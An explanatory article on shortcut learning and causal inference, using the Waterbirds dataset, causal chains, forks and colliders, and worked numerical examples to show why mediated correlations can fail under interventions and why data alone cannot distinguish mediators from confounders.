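# Predictive shortcuts that are not caused by confounding: mediators, interventions and the limits of debiasing

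## What is a shortcut, and what does an intervention do to a correlation?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a predictor's reliance on a correlation that is not part of the intended solution to its task and that may fail in use. The usual example is a program that classifies photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds from the background. Gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water, so the background usually indicates the type of bird, but the program can misclassify a gull photographed in a wood.

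Much of the writing on shortcuts attributes them to a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Many other correlations come from a chain of causes, from the effects of what the program predicts, or from how someone chose the data. The source matters in practice because a change in the world that breaks one kind of correlation can leave another intact.

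The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird got the matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. A rule that labels each image by its background alone therefore gets 4,555 of 4,795 training images right, or 95%. In the test images, half of each kind of bird is on each background, so the same rule gets 50% right.

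Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on these pictures. It scored 97.3% on average, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst combination. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination. The background rule would score 95% and 0%, so the network seems to have learned to use the background before it learned to use the birds.

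Newer models still have the problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that classify a picture by comparing it with text, without further training. On the worst combination of bird and background, they scored 51.3% and 50.9%. The paper also reports more than 90% for a new method, even when the training data for the bird task contain no mismatched birds. The method first pastes each bird onto many random backgrounds and trains the model to give the same internal representation every time. This result is encouraging for Waterbirds, but it helps a great deal to know in advance that the background is the problem and to be able to replace it freely.

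### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill, where the knob affects the gas level, the gas level affects the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph omits the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

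Three variables in a row can be joined in three ways, and each has its own pattern of correlation.

In a **chain**, A → B → C, the middle variable B is a mediator, a variable on a directed path from A to C that carries A's effect to C. If a knob controls the gas level and the gas level controls the flame, the knob's position and the flame correlate. Conditioning on the gas level, which means comparing only cases where it is the same, removes the correlation, because the knob's position then gives no further information about the flame.

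In a **fork**, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a confounder. The encyclopedia's example is Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency raises both her chance of eating a banana and her chance of getting a migraine from 10% to 90%. Bananas don't affect her migraines, but she gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. Conditioning on the deficiency removes this gap, because her chance of a migraine is 90% on deficient days and 10% on other days, whether or not she eats a banana.

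A **collider** is a common effect of two causes, the middle of A → B ← C. The causes can be independent and become correlated only when we condition on the effect or select cases by it. Suppose a photo library accepts a bird picture if the bird is rare or the scenery is striking, and each is independently true of 20% of submissions. Striking scenery then appears in 20% of the accepted pictures of rare birds, but in all of the accepted pictures of common birds, because they would otherwise have been rejected. Training a classifier on the library's pictures therefore exposes it to a correlation between birds and scenery that did not exist among the submissions.

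(There are exceptions to "the ends correlate". Two causal paths can cancel exactly, for instance, but that takes a numerical coincidence.)

In both the chain and the fork, the two end variables correlate, and conditioning on the middle variable removes the correlation. An intervention can distinguish the two structures.

### Replacing one mechanism

A mechanism is the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes. On the grill, the flame's mechanism is gas level times igniter. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so the flame is low regardless of the knob and the igniter. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob set it, because an intervention affects only variables that follow from the changed one along the arrows. On the graph, the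 intervention removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrow out of it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(B = b), to keep it apart from merely observing that B = b. For Cheryl the two give very different answers:

- P(migraine | she eats a banana) ≈ 0.65, and P(migraine | she doesn't) ≈ 0.12
- P(migraine | do(banana)) = P(migraine | do(no banana)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

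If someone else decides each morning whether Cheryl gets a banana, her getting one is no longer evidence about her potassium, and the correlation disappears. If the same frequencies had instead come from a chain in which bananas altered her potassium and potassium altered her migraines, deciding for her would leave the 65% and the 12% unchanged.

The general formula is short. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, P(variable | its direct causes). An intervention on the variable X_k swaps out one factor:

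P*(x₁, …, xₙ) = P†(x_k) × ∏ P(x_i | direct causes of x_i), where the product runs over every i other than k.

P† is the distribution the intervention imposes. If it puts all its weight on one value, the intervention *fixes* the variable, as do(B = b) does. If it spreads its weight over several values, as a coin toss does in a randomized trial, the intervention *changes the distribution*. P† may still depend on the variable's old causes, but in a new way.

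Different interventions can have different effects on the accuracy of a predictor that uses a shortcut. One such predictor is a rule that classifies the birds in the Waterbirds training images by their background. If we put every bird on water, the rule calls them all waterbirds, which is right for 1,113 of 4,795 images, or 23%. If we choose each bird's background by coin toss, the rule is right half the time. If we give 95% of each kind of bird the wrong background, it is right 5% of the time. The claim that "the shortcut fails under intervention" is therefore incomplete unless we know which mechanism changed and what replaced it.

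Outside the laboratory, interventions more often change how a variable depends on its causes than fix it at a set value. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or adopts a new treatment guideline. In this field, an environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, in which some mechanisms may differ from those elsewhere. A gentler change, called a soft intervention, influences a variable without removing the effects of its other causes. The encyclopedia gives the example of paying parolees a regular sum to see whether money reduces reoffending. The payments change their income, but it still depends on savings, jobs and family.

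Researchers can also intervene on one picture at a time. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, swapped the background behind the same bird and used swaps to another background of the same type as a control. They studied the margin, the gap between a model's scores for its two best guesses, as a measure of confidence. The swap moved the margin in CLIP and SigLIP models, so the background affected the models' confidence and was not merely correlated with it.

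### What counts as spurious

The definitions used most often here come from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024). A task has a target Y and an input X, which contains many features. A feature is relevant if the intended solution uses it. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

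Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on what somebody wants the model to do. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the shape of the beak would be spurious. The definition does not involve causes or the strength of the correlation, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

Steinmann and colleagues separate spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist before anybody collects data. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations arise because the dataset misrepresents the world. If one photographer signs all his pictures and happens to supply only waterbirds, the signature predicts the label only in that dataset. The correlation in the photo library that favors rare birds and striking scenery is also sampling-induced, because inclusion in the library is a collider. A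 model can learn to rely on either kind, because training rewards accurate labels and the labels don't indicate which features the designers had in mind.

Other researchers emphasize instability. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls features and their correlations with the label spurious because they tend to change when the distribution of real-world data shifts. This definition covers a slightly different set of correlations from one based on intent, since an unintended correlation can be very stable and an intended one can be fragile. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists several competing definitions and concludes that the field still has no unified formal one. The word "spurious" is especially awkward for mediated correlations, since real causes produce them.

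The term "confounder" is used even less consistently. In causal inference it means a common cause, but as Steinmann and colleagues point out, much machine-learning research uses it for any shortcut, or for the feature behind one. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) uses causal diagrams but still defines a confounder broadly, as a variable that causes spurious associations between features and response. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) keeps to the causal meaning and lists selection bias and reverse causation as other sources of non-causal dependence. The loose usage can mislead because some shortcuts don't come from a common cause, as Steinmann and colleagues illustrate with a simple causal chain.

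Waterbirds, a popular benchmark for spurious correlations, shows how easily a mediator can be mistaken for a confounder. Steinmann and colleagues draw the bird's characteristics as a common cause of its habitat and its label, which makes them a confounder. This seems fair for birds in the wild, but Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset by labelling each bird by its species and then choosing a background according to the label. The causal arrows therefore run from label to background to picture, which makes the background a mediator. The species can be drawn as a cause of the label, but it influences the background only through the label.

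### Where a mediator can stand

A shortcut is mediated when its correlation runs through a mediator and needs no common cause. The mediator can be in one of three positions relative to the input and the target, and the consequences differ considerably between them.

A shortcut can come from a variable on the causal path between a feature and the target. Suppose a model predicts which pneumonia patients will die, with asthma among its inputs. Doctors worry about asthmatics and give them intensive treatment, so asthma → treatment → death. Suppose also that 10% of patients without asthma die, and that 15% of asthmatics would die under ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive treatment. If every asthmatic gets the treatment, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for other patients, and the model learns that asthma is a good sign. This is correct within those records,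 because asthma leads to better survival by prompting doctors to treat patients intensively. If the hospital stops doing so, the death rate among asthmatics rises to 15% while the model still predicts 5%.

A shortcut can be a mediator, which lies on a causal path from the target to the input. A collapsed lung leads doctors to insert a chest drain, and the drain shows up on the next X-ray, so the path is disease → device → image. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs can do well by detecting drains, but it will then miss patients who haven't been treated yet, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. The disease also directly changes how the lung looks on the X-ray, and the designers wanted the model to use that effect. The Waterbirds dataset, as built, has the same structure, with the background in place of the drain.

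Suppose that sex affects the size of a brain structure, which in turn affects the chance of a disorder that doctors later diagnose. A model predicts the diagnosis from the brain scan alone. The graph is sex → brain structure → diagnosis, and the mediator is the model's input, X. The model's prediction, Ŷ, will differ on average between men and women even if the model uses only the structure that matters for the disorder. The scan contains no irrelevant object that could be cropped out to remove this difference, and removing everything related to sex would also remove some of the information that predicts the disorder.

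This last case changes if doctors diagnose the disorder more readily in men than in women with identical brains. Sex then also affects the diagnosis by a route that bypasses the scan, which makes it a common cause of the input and the target, and so a confounder in the strict sense. Real data may well contain both routes, in which case only part of the correlation between sex and diagnosis passes through the input.

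## Which predictions in a causal chain survive which interventions?

The pneumonia and X-ray examples both have a second causal route alongside the mediator. A chain of three numerical variables with a single route, A → B → C, is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how well each variable predicts the others before and after an intervention.

Let A vary around an average of zero with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. B is A plus some noise, and C is B plus some more noise:

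- B = A + ε_B
- C = B + ε_C

Both noise terms also have mean 0 and variance 1, and A, ε_B and ε_C are independent. The variances of independent terms add, so B has variance 2 and C has variance 3.

We also need the covariances, which measure how much two variables move together. For variables that average zero, the covariance is the average of their product. B and C each equal A plus noise that is independent of A, so Cov(A, B) and Cov(A, C) both equal the variance of A, which is 1. C equals B plus noise that is independent of B, so Cov(B, C) equals the variance of B, which is 2.

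The best straight-line prediction of Y from X multiplies X by the slope Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the prediction and the truth, is Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)² / Var(X). This gives:

- C from A: slope 1/1 = 1, error 3 − 1 = 2
- C from B: slope 2/2 = 1, error 3 − 4/2 = 1
- B from C: slope 2/3, error 2 − 4/3 = 2/3

The errors for C also follow from the equations, since C − A is ε_B + ε_C and C − B is ε_C. The slope for B is 2/3 because one third of C's variance is its own noise. When C is high, part of the reason is usually that ε_C was high, so the best guess for B is closer to zero than C is.

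As a baseline, we can ignore the inputs and always guess zero. The error is then the variance of the variable we are predicting, which is 3 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A.

### Randomizing one variable at a time

Now suppose that somebody takes over one of the variables and draws its values from a random number generator, with the same mean and variance as before. Each variable on its own then looks just as it did, so any rise in error comes from a broken relationship. The predictor keeps the rule it learned from the old data. The mean squared errors are:

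| Prediction | Rule | No intervention | Randomize A | Randomize B | Randomize C | Always guess zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C from A | A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C from B | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B from A | A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B from C | 2C/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2 |
| A from B | B/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A from C | C/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| B from A and C | (A + C)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

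Randomizing A changes nothing, because A had no causes to lose.

After B is randomized, A no longer predicts C, because C is now just the random B plus noise. The rule still moves its guess with A, so its error is the variance of C plus the variance of A, 3 + 1 = 4, which is worse than the error of 3 from always guessing zero. B and C still predict each other exactly as before, since the intervention did not change the arrow between them.

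Randomizing C breaks every rule that predicts C and every rule that predicts from C. Before the intervention, B predicted C more accurately than A did, but now the rule using B has an error of 5 and the rule using A has an error of 4. B varies more than A, so a rule that follows B makes larger mistakes once B is irrelevant to C. Good accuracy before an intervention is therefore no evidence that a rule's error will stay small after it.

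Complete randomization is an extreme case. Suppose instead that a new policy only weakens A's influence on B, so that B = kA + noise, with enough noise to keep B's variance at 2. The old rule for predicting C from A then has an error of 4 − 2k. The error is 2 at the original k = 1 and 3 at k = ½, which is no better than always guessing zero. If the policy reverses the influence, so that k = −1, the error is 6.

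Keeping the variances fixed also makes some of the predictions in the table look more robust than they are. Suppose somebody raises the variance of A from 1 to 9 and changes nothing else. Predicting B from A still has an error of 1, and so does predicting C from B. But predicting B from C with the old rule, 2C/3, now has an error of 1.56, while the best rule for the new situation, 10C/11, has an error of 0.91. The best slope is the share of C's variance that comes from B, and that share has risen from 2/3 to 10/11. So predictions from cause to effect remain accurate when the variance of the cause changes, but predictions from effect to cause generally need recalibrating.

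### Adding an effect to the predictors

On the original data, the best predictor of B from A and C is their average, (A + C)/2. Its error is (ε_B − ε_C)/2, which has a variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for A alone and 0.67 for C alone. An ordinary training procedure will find this predictor.

If somebody then randomizes C, the error of the combined rule rises to 2, the same as always guessing zero. The rule misses B by A/2 + ε_B − C/2, three terms whose variances are 0.25, 1 and 0.75. Predicting from A alone still gives an error of 1. The chest drain in the X-ray example poses the same danger, because doctors may change when they insert drains.

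We should sometimes still use C. If somebody randomizes C in a fraction p of cases, the combined rule has an average error of 0.5 + 1.5p, which is below 1 as long as p is less than a third. So someone who cares about average error and expects C's mechanism to fail rarely should keep using C, while someone who cares about the worst case, or expects the mechanism to change everywhere at once, should stick to A. We can't tell from the old data which expectation is right. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) makes the general point that no method can generalize to a changed setting without assumptions about how it relates to the old one. Here we need an assumption about which mechanisms people are likely to change.

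### Direct causes and invariant prediction

In the table, the prediction of B from A fails only when somebody randomizes B, and the prediction of C from B fails only when somebody randomizes C. In both cases, the predictor is the direct cause of the variable it predicts. In general, the direct causes of a variable, taken together, predict it under any intervention except one on that variable itself.

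Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, consider several environments that differ because somebody has intervened on variables other than the target, Y. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then the same in every environment. This holds whether the interventions fix a variable at one value, draw it at random or only disturb its noise, and we don't need to know which variables they affected. In the linear case, Y is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and the weights and the noise distribution are the same in every environment.

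The mechanism for Y depends only on Y's direct causes and the noise. If the mechanism and its noise stay the same, it makes no difference how the direct causes got their values. But the prediction of C from A can fail, because A affects C only through the mechanism for B, which an intervention can replace.

The word "all" also matters, because a rule that uses only some of the direct causes can fail. Suppose A also affects C directly, so that C = A + B + ε_C. The slope for predicting C from A alone is now 2, because a unit of A adds one unit to C directly and another through B. If somebody randomizes B, keeping its variance at 2, only the direct effect of A remains, and the old slope is twice as large as it should be. The rule's error rises from 2 to 4, which is again no better than always guessing zero. A rule that uses both A and B has an error of 1 before and after B is randomized.

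Measurement error in the mediator causes a similar problem, because it makes the indirect cause useful for prediction again. In the original chain, as with the gas grill, a predictor of C that has B as an input does not need A. But if the recorded B has its own error with a variance of 1, the best rule for C is the average of A and the recorded B. Its error is 1.5, against 1.67 for a rule that uses the recorded B alone. If somebody randomizes B, the error of the rule that also uses A rises to 2, while the other stays at 1.67.

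Two further conditions must hold. The target and its direct causes must not share a hidden cause that the predictor leaves out, though Peters and colleagues develop an extension for some cases of this kind. The intervention must also leave the target's mechanism unchanged, which may be hard to verify. For example, a new treatment guideline could change both who receives a drug and how nurses monitor the patients who receive it. In the chain, that would be an intervention on both B and C, and even the prediction of C from B could then fail.

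Peters and colleagues use the rule in reverse to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from two or more environments and tests, for every subset of the available predictors, whether the subset's relationship with the target is the same across environments. It then reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. Since the full set of direct causes should pass, the method should rarely report a variable that is not a direct cause, and the researcher can set a limit on how often this happens.

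The chain is small enough to run through by hand. Let B be the target, and let the second environment be one in which A has a variance of 9. There are four subsets of the predictors A and C to try:

- The empty subset fails, because B's variance rises from 2 to 10.
- C alone fails, because the slope changes from 2/3 to 10/11.
- A alone passes, with a slope of 1 and an error of 1 in both environments.
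- A and C together also pass, because (A + C)/2 remains the best rule and its error remains 0.5.

A is the only variable common to the two subsets that pass, so the method correctly identifies A as a direct cause of B. The risky predictor (A + C)/2 passed the test. Neither environment changed C's mechanism, so the data contained no sign that relying on C was risky.

If the second environment had instead randomized C and kept its variance, the empty subset and A alone would have passed. These subsets have nothing in common, so the method would have reported no causes, which is unhelpful but not wrong. With a single environment, the method always reports no causes. How much researchers can learn this way depends on what happened to vary between their environments, which also matters for methods that use several environments to find unlabelled shortcuts.

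In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the preprint of the same paper, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) tried the method on yeast. They used existing measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes, treating 160 normal samples as one environment and 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene as the other. To check a claim that one gene affects another, they used the strain lacking the first gene, which they had kept out of the data behind that claim. They counted the claim as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain was in the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range.

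The method produced eight checkable pairs, and six were correct. Random guessing is right 9.2% of the time and would get more than four out of eight less than once in a thousand tries. The other methods tested got at most two of their top eight right. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement that the model fit the data well, the main version of the method got 9 out of 21 right, a much lower success rate but still well above chance.

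This is good evidence that stable relationships tend to be causal. It is weaker evidence about the difference between direct and indirect causes, which matters most in a chain, because the check counted both as correct. In a chain of genes A → B → C, deleting A would change C, so a claim that A affects C would have passed.

### Autonomy

The idea long predates machine learning. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the degree that it would continue to hold if other parts of the system changed. He gave the example of driving a car on a flat, dry road to establish a very accurate relationship between the pressure on the gas pedal and the car's top speed. We could drive by this relationship, but a change to any working part of the car might break it. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are far more autonomous, because they describe how some parts work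 regardless of what happens to the others.

Haavelmo called a relationship confluent if it comes from combining two or more others, and he pointed out that it can never be more autonomous than the ones it comes from. The relationship between A and C is confluent because it comes from substituting the first equation of the chain into the second, which gives C = A + ε_B + ε_C. This equation is a true description of the data, but a change to either of the original two can break it. The second equation, C = B + ε_C, does not depend on the first, so it still holds when only the first changes.

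An equation can fit the data closely without being autonomous, as Haavelmo illustrated with demand for a commodity. Suppose that consumption depends on the commodity's price and on income, both relative to the cost of living. If all three have happened to follow regular paths over time, an economist may find an equation that fits the past better than an approximation of the demand function does. But its coefficients will be wrong, and it will fail as soon as prices take another path. Similarly, the rule (A + C)/2 fits the original data better than A alone but breaks more easily.

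But a relationship with little autonomy can last a long time. Haavelmo distinguished autonomy, which concerns the changes that *could* happen, from persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. If nobody interferes with B for twenty years, A will predict C for twenty years, but we will learn little from that record about how well A would predict C if somebody did interfere.

A participant in the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* distinguished two senses of "autonomy". The economist Ragnar Frisch, from whom Haavelmo had taken the term, meant a feature that stays the same when other things change. The economist Tjalling Koopmans meant a relationship that we can take out of one model and insert into another. Someone who trains a predictor in one hospital and uses it in another wants something close to the second sense. They can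 reuse the equation for C given B even if A influences B differently in the new hospital.

Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo with first recognizing that economic models could guide policy, and presents the modern mathematics of intervention as a development of that insight. Peters and colleagues also cite him for the assumption behind invariant causal prediction, that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Haavelmo called finding equations that stay unchanged an art, based on intuition and factual knowledge, and thought there was no formula for it. Invariant causal prediction automates part of that work, but only for the changes that occur in its environments.

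### Predicting a cause from its effect

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues use the chain A → B → C to argue that dealing with confounders may not remove every shortcut. In their first example, we can predict B from C, but they consider this unreliable if someone intervenes on B. In their second, we can predict C from A, but this is unreliable if someone intervenes on C. Their conclusion is right, but neither example supports it very well.

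C still tracks B after an intervention on B, so the error in predicting B from C stays at 0.67 in the table. The intervention can change the base rate of B, which is how often each value of B occurs.

Suppose B is whether a valve is open and C is a gauge that is right 90% of the time, whether the valve is open or closed. If the valve is open half the time, a reading of "open" is correct in 90% of cases. Now suppose someone sets the valve at random, so that it is open only 10% of the time. In 100 cases, the gauge will read "open" in 9 of the 10 where the valve is open and 9 of the 90 where it is closed. A reading of "open" is now correct only half the time, so a predictor that still gives 90% confidence is 40 percentage points too high.

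In that sense Steinmann and colleagues have a point, but a predictor that knows the new base rate can easily correct for the change, because the gauge is as accurate as before. Given a reading of "open", the odds that the valve is open used to be 9:1. The prior odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9, so we divide by nine and get even odds, which is correct. This correction would not help if somebody had intervened on C by disconnecting the gauge and making it show random readings, because the readings would then carry no information about the valve.

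(If somebody fixes the valve in the open position for good, the correlation between valve and gauge does disappear, because the valve no longer varies. But then nobody who knows this needs the gauge.)

If somebody intervenes on C, predicting C from A fails. Predicting C from B, its direct cause, also fails, as does predicting C from anything else that doesn't reveal what the intervention did, so mediation isn't the reason for the failure.

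In a causal chain A → B → C, a prediction can fail even when the intervention leaves the target's own mechanism intact. If somebody sets C, C no longer predicts B, but A still does. If somebody sets B, A no longer predicts C, but B still does.

### A chain without a confounder

The failure of A to predict C is the more important of the two because confounding plays no part in it. The data alone can't establish this, since a fork can yield the same data, but suppose we know that the chain is the true graph. Then no variable causes both A and C. C has a mean of a and a variance of 2 whether A happens to equal a or somebody sets it to a. In symbols, P(C | A = a) = P(C | do(A = a)).

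So the correlation between A and C passes the tests a careful statistician would apply. Back-door adjustment estimates an effect by averaging over measured variables that block every non-causal path. There are no such paths here, so the adjustment returns the original slope of 1. A randomized trial of A would give the same slope.

Randomizing B doubles the error in predicting C from A, from 2 to 4, but introduces no confounding. Observing A and setting A still lead to the same distribution for C, which now has a mean of zero whatever the value of A. The error grows because the predictor learned a true causal effect of A on C, and the intervention reduced that effect from 1 to 0.

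## Can data tell a mediator from a confounder?

Observational data alone usually can't distinguish a mediator from a confounder, because holding either one fixed removes the correlation between the other two variables. The social scientist Herbert Simon illustrated the problem with two examples in "Spurious Correlation: A Causal Interpretation" (1954).

In the first example, groups with more married people ate less candy. These groups were also older, and among groups of the same average age, marriage and candy consumption were almost uncorrelated. In the second example, groups of female employees with more married members had more absences from work. These groups also did more housework, and with housework held constant, marriage and absence were almost uncorrelated.

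The two examples have the same pattern of correlations, but most people would interpret them differently. They would conclude that age is a confounder in the first, so marriage does not make people eat less candy, and that housework is a mediator in the second, so marriage does lead to absences. These conclusions rely on the common-sense assumption that marriage can't change a person's age but can change how much housework she does. Simon argued that correlations support a causal conclusion only when combined with such assumptions. Three variables have six possible arrows between them, two for each pair, but only three correlations, which are too few to determine all the arrows.

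The sociologists Patricia Kendall and Paul Lazarsfeld had already named the two cases in "Problems of Survey Analysis" (1950). They studied how a correlation changes when a researcher holds a third variable, the "test variable", constant. If the correlation disappears, they called the result an explanation when the test variable came before the supposed cause, and an interpretation when it came between the supposed cause and its effect. According to *Some Problems of Causal Interpretation of Statistical Relationships* (Nowak, 1959), they reserved the word "spurious" for correlations that disappear because of an earlier variable. The distinction is part of elaboration, a general strategy that Lazarsfeld and Samuel Stouffer invented in the 1930s to compensate for the lack of experiments in social science, according to *Paul Lazarsfeld's Methodological Innovations and Their Importance Today*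 (Jeřábek, 2022).

Later statistical methods have not removed the ambiguity. Researchers usually measure both mediation and confounding by how much the relationship between two variables changes when they add a third to the analysis. *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* (MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood, 2000) concludes that the two are statistically identical and that researchers can distinguish them only on conceptual grounds.

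The direction of the change does not distinguish mediators from confounders either, because adjusting for both kinds of variable can strengthen a relationship, which statisticians call suppression. Appetite is a mediator if exercise increases it, and the effect of exercise on weight will then look larger among people with equal appetites. If doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, sickness is a confounder, and the drug's benefit will look larger when we compare equally sick patients.

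### A fork that matches the chain

The numerical chain A → B → C has an exact double. For the fork A ← B → C, let B have a variance of 2 and let

- A = B/2 + noise with variance 1/2
- C = B + noise with variance 1

A then has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and C has variance 2 + 1 = 3. Cov(A, B) is half the variance of B, or 1. Cov(B, C) is 2, and Cov(A, C) is half of that, or 1. These values all match the chain. If B and the noise are normal (bell-shaped), the entire joint distribution matches, because a normal distribution depends only on its means, variances and covariances.

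In both cases, the slope for predicting C from A is 1, and it falls to 0 when we add B to the predictors. In the chain, this drop of 1 is A's effect on C through B. In the fork, A has no effect on C, and the drop is the bias from B, the common cause of A and C. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same drop.

In the grill example, let B be the gas level and C the flame. A is the knob that controls the gas in the chain and a gauge that measures it in the fork. The knob and the gauge can predict the flame equally well, but predictions from them fail under different interventions. The table gives the mean squared error of guessing C = A when somebody randomizes one variable without changing its mean or variance. The error was 2 in the original data. The table includes the reversed chain C → B → A, which can also produce the same data.

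| Causal graph | Randomize A | Randomize B | Randomize C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fork, A ← B → C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reversed chain, C → B → A | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Randomizing B removes the correlation between A and C in the chain but not in the fork, while randomizing A removes it only in the fork. Someone who expects a new policy to change B therefore needs the causal graph to know whether A will still predict C. They can't learn that graph from the original data, however much of it they have.

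The equivalence does not depend on these numbers. By the definition of conditional probability, P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b), since both equal the probability of a and b together. If we multiply both sides by P(c | b), we get

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b) = P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b).

The left side is the formula for a chain and the right side is the formula for a fork, so every chain has a fork with the same joint distribution, and vice versa.

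We can sometimes tell the chain from the fork by assuming more about the mechanisms. Suppose A and ε_B in the chain are coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. Then B is −2, 0 or 2. When B is 2, A must be 1, so A equals B/2 exactly. When B is 0, A is 1 or −1, so it differs from B/2 by 1. In a fork where A is B/2 plus independent noise, the size of this difference could not depend on B. A researcher who is sure that every mechanism adds independent noise can therefore reject the fork. But a fork whose noise depends on B also fits the data, so rejecting the fork is justified only if the assumption about noise is.

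Observational data can at least rule out the case where B is a collider and A and C have no other connection, because conditioning on B would then create a correlation between A and C instead of removing one.

If holding the middle variable fixed reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it, the data rule out fewer causal graphs. Nowak describes a survey of Warsaw students in which their family's professional status and income each predicted how strongly they opposed egalitarianism, even with the other held constant. The researchers concluded that profession influenced the students' attitudes both directly and through income. They based the arrow from profession to income on their knowledge of how people earn money. A graph with arrows between all three pairs of variables can fit any joint distribution, whichever variable comes first.

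### Time order and knowledge of the process

If A happens before B, B can't cause A, which rules out the fork and the reversed chain. Using time order is the simplest way to resolve the ambiguity, and Kendall and Lazarsfeld relied on it.

Time order and conditional independence together do not rule out a hidden confounder. Suppose a cook always switches on the kitchen light and then turns on the gas. The light comes on before the gas flows and predicts the flame, but adds no information about the flame once we know the gas level. These observations fit a chain from light to gas to flame, but the true graph is light ← cook → gas → flame, so if someone else flipped the light switch, the flame would not change.

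The order of events can also mislead. Marini and Singer (1988), in *Causality in the Social Sciences*, warn that people act with a purpose, so the order of their actions may not show the direction of causation. A couple may move to a bigger house before having a child because they plan to have one. Records can also list events in the wrong order. If a hospital enters a diagnosis days after treating the disease, the treatment can come first in a model's training data.

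Knowledge of how the data arose is often better evidence. We know that the background in Waterbirds is a mediator because the dataset's creators chose each background according to the label. For a medical dataset, somebody has to know why doctors order a scan or insert a device. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* similarly says that, in research on the causes of disease, telling a confounder from a mediator depends on knowledge of the disease's mechanisms. But such knowledge can be uncertain. Hayes, Preacher and Myers (2011) point out that in many published tests of mediation, including the examples in their own chapter, only theoretical or logical argument supports the assumed order of cause and effect.

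### What an experiment can settle

Randomizing A distinguishes the chain from the fork, because the correlation with C survives only in the chain. But it does not prove that B is the mediator. Suppose that a hidden variable U affects both B and C, and that B has no effect on C at all:

- B = A + U
- C = A + U + ε_C

Let U have variance 1, like the noise in the original chain. Since A + U equals B, the data satisfy C = B + ε_C and look exactly like data from the chain, even when A is randomized. Only randomizing B reveals the difference. The error in predicting C from A then stays at 2, whereas in the chain it rises to 4.

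This problem is common in real trials. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to an invitation to job-search workshops and 552 to a booklet of tips. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression partly by helping people find work. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of depression between the two groups, but the researchers did not randomize who found work. Healthier people may be more likely to find a job and less likely to be depressed, even if having a job does not improve their mood. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* gives this as the usual reason that the assumption of no hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome fails.

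Calculating how much of an effect passes through the mediator is even harder. For the workshops, it would require knowing how depressed people would be if they attended but had the job status they would have had with only the booklet. Nobody can observe that combination, and Steen and Vansteelandt note that no study design can verify the assumptions used in place of that observation. But this quantity is rarely needed to find out whether a predictor will stay accurate when B changes. Randomizing B and checking the predictor's error is enough, at least when the expected change resembles the randomization.

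Editing a model's inputs tests the model rather than the process that produced its training data. The background swaps by Sahoo and colleagues showed that backgrounds affect a model's confidence, but a model can respond to a background in the same way whether the background was a mediator or a confounder in that process.

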